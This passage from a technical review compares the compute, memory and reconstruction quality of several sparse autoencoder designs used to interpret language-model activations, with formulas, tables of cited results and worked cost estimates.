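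Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical method that divides activation space into overlapping regions. Each region k has a centre μ_k and R directions along which activations vary around it, stored in a matrix W_k. The model describes the region as a Gaussian distribution with the covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

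where Ψ is a diagonal matrix for the remaining noise. To assign an activation, the model computes how likely each region is to have produced it:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, C_j)

Here π_k is the region's overall share of the data and N(x | μ, C) is the Gaussian density. The sum in the denominator covers all K regions, so the model has to score every one of them for each activation. With the standard formula for inverting C_k, this takes about

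K(R + 1) d

multiplications, one product for the region's centre and one for each direction. The largest models in the paper had about 32,000 regions with ten directions each, so scoring them takes as much arithmetic as the encoder of a flat SAE with 352,000 features. Shafran and colleagues chose ten directions partly to keep training manageable.

Training takes more arithmetic than training a flat SAE of that size with sparse kernels, because every region has a nonzero probability of having produced each activation and so receives a gradient. Computing these gradients adds a second dense product to each training step, unless the software ignores regions with negligible probabilities.

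Scoring the centres first, and then only the directions of the few nearest regions, could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to 11. But this shortcut would sometimes miss the right region, because a region can extend far from its centre along its own directions.

The mixture recovered only 38% of each shape's variance in the synthetic test. The mixture models each activation as coming from a single region, but every data point in the test was the sum of points on four shapes. A probability-weighted average of several regions can't reproduce such a sum.

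Fel and colleagues raised the recovery to 88% by keeping the regions' directions but changing how the model combines them. For each activation, they picked the few subspaces that fit best and used least squares to solve for their coordinates together. They regard this as a practical fix rather than a consistent statistical model, because it drops the assumption of one region per activation.

The least-squares step would add only about 0.5% to the arithmetic of scoring 32,000 regions, assuming four regions of ten directions each and the 4,096-number activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Shafran and colleagues studied. The fix doesn't reduce the scoring work, because the software still has to score every region to find the ones that fit best.

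## Comparison with flat top-k autoencoders at frontier width

### Widths reached so far

The widest flat SAEs described in this literature, both from 2024, have 16 million features (on GPT-4) and 34 million (on Claude 3 Sonnet). Several later runs were smaller. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a flat top-k SAE with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active, on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, and trained it for one pass over the data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, had 14 NVIDIA H20 GPUs and about 9 billion training tokens, but their SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B have at most 65,536 features each. The "millions" in the title is a total across many SAEs. One SAE of that size at each of the 84 places they studied in the model would give 5.5 million features.

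SAEs with groups or experts have mostly been narrower still:

| Design | Language model | Largest known width | Fraction of 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 1 |
| Flat | GPT-4 | 16 million | about 1/2 |
| Flat | GPT-4o base | 2.1 million | 1/16 |
| H-SAE, counting every child | Gemma 2 2B | 1.06 million | 1/32 |
| Group-sparse | Qwen3-8B | 262,144 | 1/130 |
| Switch SAE | GPT-2 small | 196,608 | 1/170 |
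| SASA | Mistral-7B | 32,768 | 1/1,000 |
| Scale SAE | GPT-2 small | 24,576 | 1/1,400 |

Some of these widths overstate the design's capacity, because an H-SAE's child features are less flexible than ordinary ones and the group-sparse SAE for Qwen3-8B has only about 23,000 live features. The Claude SAE also had many dead features, but about 12 million of its features were alive.

The Switch SAE's entry may be too low, because Mudide and colleagues also plotted scaling curves for SAEs with 64 experts but didn't give those widths in the text. The largest Switch SAE width they do give is about 1/80 of the GPT-4 SAE's.

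Results could change a lot between the sizes tested so far and frontier width. In the smaller tests, the Switch SAE's disadvantage in reconstruction shrank as the SAEs grew, and so did the groups' advantage in the vision tests of Fel and colleagues. If both trends continued, which nobody has checked, experts would look better at frontier width than they do now, and groups would look worse.

### The designs side by side

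The next table applies the formulas from earlier sections to the running example, so all its figures are calculated rather than measured. Both expert designs have 128 experts, and each group has three features. The memory columns assume that the software stores all the scores for a batch of 8,192 activations at once.

| Design | Total features | Encoder FLOPs per activation | Values ranked per activation | Pre-activation memory | Weight memory |
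|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 16.8 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 16.8 million | 275 GB | 550 GB |
| Groups, equal width | 16.8 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 5.6 million | 275 GB | 550 GB |
| Groups, one for each flat feature | 50.3 million | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 16.8 million | 825 GB | 1,650 GB |
| One active expert | 16.8 million | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 128, then 131,072 | 2.1 GB | 550 GB |
| Two active experts | 16.8 million | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 128, then 262,144 | 4.3 GB | 550 GB |

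At equal width, grouping only shortens the ranking. The third row compares the designs at an equal number of concepts, assuming that each flat feature and each group stands for one concept. Every figure except the ranking is then three times as large for the grouped SAE. That difference would disappear if the flat SAE used three features for each concept.

Tied weights, as in the Grassmannian featurizer, would halve the weight memory in both group rows.

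Chunking would also reduce the memory a flat SAE needs for its pre-activations, so the real advantage of experts at this width is that they reduce encoder arithmetic. How much this helps depends on the encoder's share of total compute.

### When the encoder matters

Every activation has to come from a forward pass of the language model, and for a small SAE, this pass can take much longer than the SAE's own computation. Dalili and Mahdavi report that collecting activations for a million tokens from Mistral-7B took 196.8 seconds, while the SAE's forward pass took 3.3 seconds and its backward pass took 4.6 seconds. Eliminating the SAE's computation would have shortened the whole process by less than 4%.

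The paper doesn't give the SAE's width beside these timings, but its Mistral-7B runs used 32,768 features on a single A100, and the timings are consistent with that setup. At that width, the six dense products of a training step take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per million tokens. An A100 could do that in 5.2 seconds at its peak 16-bit rate, compared with the 7.9 seconds measured.

Collecting the activations took 196.8 seconds, far longer than the arithmetic requires. The SAE reads activations after the first eight of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. These eight layers have about 1.7 billion parameters and should process a million tokens in 11 seconds at the A100's peak rate. Even the whole model should take only about 46 seconds. Overheads, such as small batches or moving data around, therefore probably took up most of the collection time. The eight layers need only about twice as many FLOPs as the SAE, but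 collection took 25 times as long. A researcher here would save more time by speeding up collection than by making any change to the SAE.

FLOPs also give a general rule. A language model does about two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses, and so does the SAE's encoder. Write A for the number of parameters the language model uses for each token, up to the layer where the SAE reads. With sparse kernels, almost all of the SAE's arithmetic is the encoder's forward pass, so

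SAE ÷ language model = 2Md / 2A = Md / A

The two do equal work when the encoder has as many parameters as the part of the language model that has to run. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters. After ℓ layers, A is about 12ℓd², and the break-even width is

M = A/d ≈ 12ℓd

After eight layers, this gives about 74,000 features for GPT-2 small and about 430,000 for Mistral-7B, using Mistral's actual parameter count. For the middle of a model with 70 billion parameters and activation vectors of length 8,192, it gives about 4.3 million, so the running example is nearly four times the break-even width. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't compare the two widest SAEs with their break-even widths.

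Mixture-of-experts language models have a lower break-even width than dense models of the same total size, because A counts only the parameters a token uses. Training an SAE entirely with dense products takes six times as much arithmetic, which divides the break-even width by six. For anyone still using dense products, writing sparse kernels is probably a better first step than trying experts, because the kernels don't change what the SAE learns.

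### Reusing activations

The balance shifts again if each activation serves more than once. Suppose R training runs share each activation. The language model's cost per run falls to A/R, and dividing the encoder's arithmetic by N reduces the total by a factor of

(A/R + Md) / (A/R + Md/N)

The table gives this factor for 128 experts. It counts only FLOPs and assumes sparse kernels.

| SAE | Encoder parameters ÷ A | Saving, each activation used once | Saving, each used ten times |
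|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 features, Mistral-7B after 8 layers | 0.08 | 1.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 24,576 features, GPT-2 small after 8 layers | 0.33 | 1.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Any SAE at the break-even width | 1 | 2.0-fold | 10-fold |
| Running example, middle of a 70-billion-parameter model | 3.9 | 4.8-fold | 31-fold |

In the running example, storing one token's activation for later use takes 16 kilobytes of disk space, so storing activations for the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 SAE would take 655 terabytes.

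Researchers can avoid storing activations by training several SAEs at once on the same batches. This works well for sweeps over sparsity levels or random seeds, and for a suite like the one from He and colleagues, because a single forward pass through Qwen3-1.7B produces activations at all 84 places. If all 84 SAEs trained together, the language model's compute per SAE would fall to 1/84, and the encoders would make up a much larger share of the total. The obstacle would then be fitting 84 SAEs in memory.

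Training on the same activations repeatedly is a weaker form of reuse because it adds no new examples of rare concepts, and finding those is the main reason to build a very wide SAE. A concept that appears three times in the training text still has only three examples after ten passes.

### Cost at equal quality

A Switch SAE reconstructs worse than a flat SAE of the same width, so the equal-width rows of the earlier table overstate its advantage. How much they overstate it depends on where the activations come from. Mudide and colleagues measured recovered loss for Switch SAEs with eight experts and 24,576 features, trained on several parts of GPT-2.

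| Part of GPT-2 | Flat top-k | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, main activation vector | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Layer 8, attention output | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| Layer 8, MLP output | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Layer 2, MLP output | 0.888 | 0.701 |

A small increase in width might close the gap on the main activation vector, but closing it on the layer 2 MLP would probably take a large increase.

Suppose a Switch SAE needs w times as many features as a flat SAE to reconstruct equally well when both have trained to convergence. Its encoder does w/N as much arithmetic per activation. It also needs more activations, by a factor of about w^0.65 if the rule that Gao and colleagues found for flat SAEs on GPT-4 carries over. For the running example, with 128 experts and a 70-billion-parameter language model:

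| Width needed, w | Activations needed | Saving in encoder compute | Saving including the language model | Weight memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × | 128-fold | 4.8-fold | 550 GB |
| 2 | 1.6 × | 41-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.1 TB |
| 4 | 2.5 × | 13-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.2 TB |
| 8 | 3.9 × | 4.1-fold | none | 4.4 TB |

At w = 8, the extra passes through the language model use up all the compute that the experts save. The table's results are sensitive to its assumptions, and the true w at this width is unknown. Mudide and colleagues report a trend that suggests w falls towards 1 as SAEs grow, in which case the top rows apply. The comparison would also be different for a researcher who doesn't need to train to convergence.

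Group-sparse autoencoders are harder to compare this way because they do better than flat ones on some measures of quality and worse on others. In Dalili and Mahdavi's equal-budget test on GPT-2, SASA did much better than the flat top-k SAE on absorption, but it would need more features or more active groups to match the flat SAE on reconstruction.

Widening a flat SAE might not close the absorption gap, whatever the compute budget, because absorption rose with width in the experiments by Muchane and colleagues. Explained variance is also a poor guide to interpretability. In the same GPT-2 test, three older designs (ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated) explained 100.0% of the variance after rounding but scored only 0.67 to 0.71 on interpretability, compared with 0.83 for both SASA and the flat top-k SAE.

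At frontier width, there is little reason to use groups on language models if the goal is the lowest reconstruction error for a given amount of compute. Someone who relies on a feature firing every time its concept appears might still accept triple the encoder compute, though the evidence for that benefit comes from SAEs about 1/500 as wide as the running example.

### SASA on half the tokens

When collecting activations takes most of the compute time, a design that learns from fewer tokens saves more time than one with a faster encoder. At the speeds measured for Mistral-7B, a run on a billion tokens takes about 57 hours on one A100. Eliminating all of the SAE's own computation would save 2.2 of those hours, and halving the number of tokens would save 28.

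Dalili and Mahdavi say that SASA makes this second saving possible. They compared it with published SAEs that had trained on twice as many tokens:

| | GPT-2, published SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral-7B, published SAE | Mistral-7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| KL score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| CE score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

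Both scores measure how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The KL score compares the full set of predicted probabilities, and the CE score compares the loss on the actual next token. SASA scored slightly worse on GPT-2 and better on Mistral-7B, where it also used fewer active features.

This comparison can't show that grouping reduced the number of tokens needed. The training differed in other ways, and Dalili and Mahdavi don't report how the published SAEs would have scored at half their budget. A flat SAE might lose very little by stopping halfway. The equal-budget test on GPT-2 is fairer, and there the flat top-k SAE reconstructed slightly better than SASA. If SASA needed markedly fewer tokens to learn to reconstruct, it should have been ahead.

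Their theory doesn't settle the matter either. For a concept with D dimensions and a permitted relative error ε, they show that a flat SAE using one feature at a time needs at least about

N = C (1/ε)^(D−1)

features, where C is a constant that depends on D. With activations spread evenly across the features, about N log N of them are needed just to give every feature one example. For SASA, they show that

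128 D² log(2d/δ) / ε²

activations are enough, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The first expression grows exponentially with D and the second only as its square, which is the basis for their claim.

However, exponential growth doesn't make the flat requirement the larger one at the sizes that seem typical. With a 10% error, a 5% chance of failure, GPT-2's d of 768 and C set to 1, the flat requirement is smaller until D reaches seven, well above the two to four dimensions typical of concepts in vision models. The comparison is also uneven, because the flat figure is a minimum, while the SASA figure is an amount guaranteed to be enough and may be far above what SASA needs. The effect could still be real, but the theorems don't predict it for a ring of months.

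### The Switch SAE in a fifth of the steps

"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" reports a larger saving, a fivefold reduction in training steps, from FLOP-matched tests on GPT-2. Taking fewer steps reduces the language model's compute as well as the SAE's, so total compute falls by the same factor whatever the SAE's width.

The training schedule lowers the learning rate over the last 20% of steps, which usually improves the final error. The flat SAE's error at step 100,000 includes that benefit. The Switch SAEs matched that error at step 20,000 with the learning rate still at its full value, which makes the result more impressive.

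Other details make the comparison less convincing. Mudide and colleagues left out the extra loss that revives dead features, so the flat SAE was probably not at its best. The compute saving was about the same with two, four and eight experts, although the eight-expert SAE had four times as many features as the two-expert one. This is probably because the flat SAE's error was barely falling by the end of training, so it would have needed a very large number of extra steps to close even a small gap in error.

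The Switch SAEs also had two to eight times as many features as the flat SAE, and wider SAEs tend to reach a given error sooner whatever their design. Suppose a flat SAE with all 196,608 features would also have needed only a fifth of the steps. That seems reasonable, since flat SAEs reconstruct better than Switch SAEs at equal width. Counting the language model's first eight layers and the encoder, with the cost per activation in units of A, the totals would be:

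Narrow flat SAE: 1 + 0.33 = 1.33

Wide flat SAE: (1 + 8 × 0.33) / 5 = 0.73

Switch SAE: (1 + 0.33) / 5 = 0.27

The Switch SAE needs one fifth as much compute as the narrow flat SAE. Widening the flat SAE would by itself reduce compute by a factor of 1.8, and the experts account for the remaining factor of 2.75. By the same reasoning, the wide flat SAE needs less compute than the narrow one whenever the narrow encoder has fewer than 4/3 as many parameters as the part of the language model that runs. Below that point, a researcher without good routing software can widen the flat SAE instead, as long as the wider SAE fits in memory.

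At frontier width, the language model accounts for a smaller part of the compute, and the experts should account for more of the benefit. In the running example, an eightfold wider flat SAE would need 6.6 times as much arithmetic per activation, counting the language model, so finishing in a fifth of the steps would no longer reduce total compute. A Switch SAE with eight experts of 16.8 million features would keep nearly all of the fivefold saving, provided the speedup held at that size and 27 terabytes of memory were available.

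### Cheaper encoders without a router

Two other designs reduce the encoder's compute without choosing among experts. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* introduces KronSAE, which builds features from pairs of scores, like the product keys that EleutherAI tried. Each of its heads computes m scores of one kind and n of another. Every pair with one score of each kind defines a feature, which can fire only if both scores are positive, and its strength is the square root of their product. A head with m = n = 4 produces 16 features from 8 encoder rows. In tests with 16,384 to 65,536 features, all on the same number of tokens, KronSAE cut the encoder's FLOPs by over 40% and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance relative to a flat top-k SAE. It also tended to have less absorption. KronSAE can't reduce the encoder's compute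 by a factor larger than the smaller of m and n, and the tests went up to m = 8, so the reduction is much smaller than 128 experts could give. A Switch SAE with a KronSAE encoder in each of its eight experts matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most settings and beat it in some.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) goes further by restricting each feature to a few entries of the activation vector. These entries are chosen at random and fixed before training, and the encoder reuses the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, with 16,384 features and 7 of 2,048 entries per feature, the decoder had 293 times fewer learned weights than a dense one and recovered 84% as much loss (0.828 against 0.983 at layer 12). With the same fraction of entries per feature, the running example would need about 10⁹ encoder FLOPs per activation, half as many as with one active expert, and its weights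 would shrink from 550 gigabytes to about one. It would still have to rank all 16.8 million scores.

The loss of quality is large, though, and a very small dense SAE is competitive. On Qwen2.5-3B, the Expander SAE with 30 entries per feature recovered 0.894 of the loss, while a dense SAE with the same number of learned decoder values but only 240 features recovered 0.906. Mendoza-Smith traces much of this gap to the encoder. When a search that picks one feature at a time and refits after each choice replaced the encoder, the Expander SAE came out slightly ahead, at 0.914 to 0.909. But the search processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the ordinary encoder, so it is too slow for the billions of activations that a frontier-width SAE has to process.
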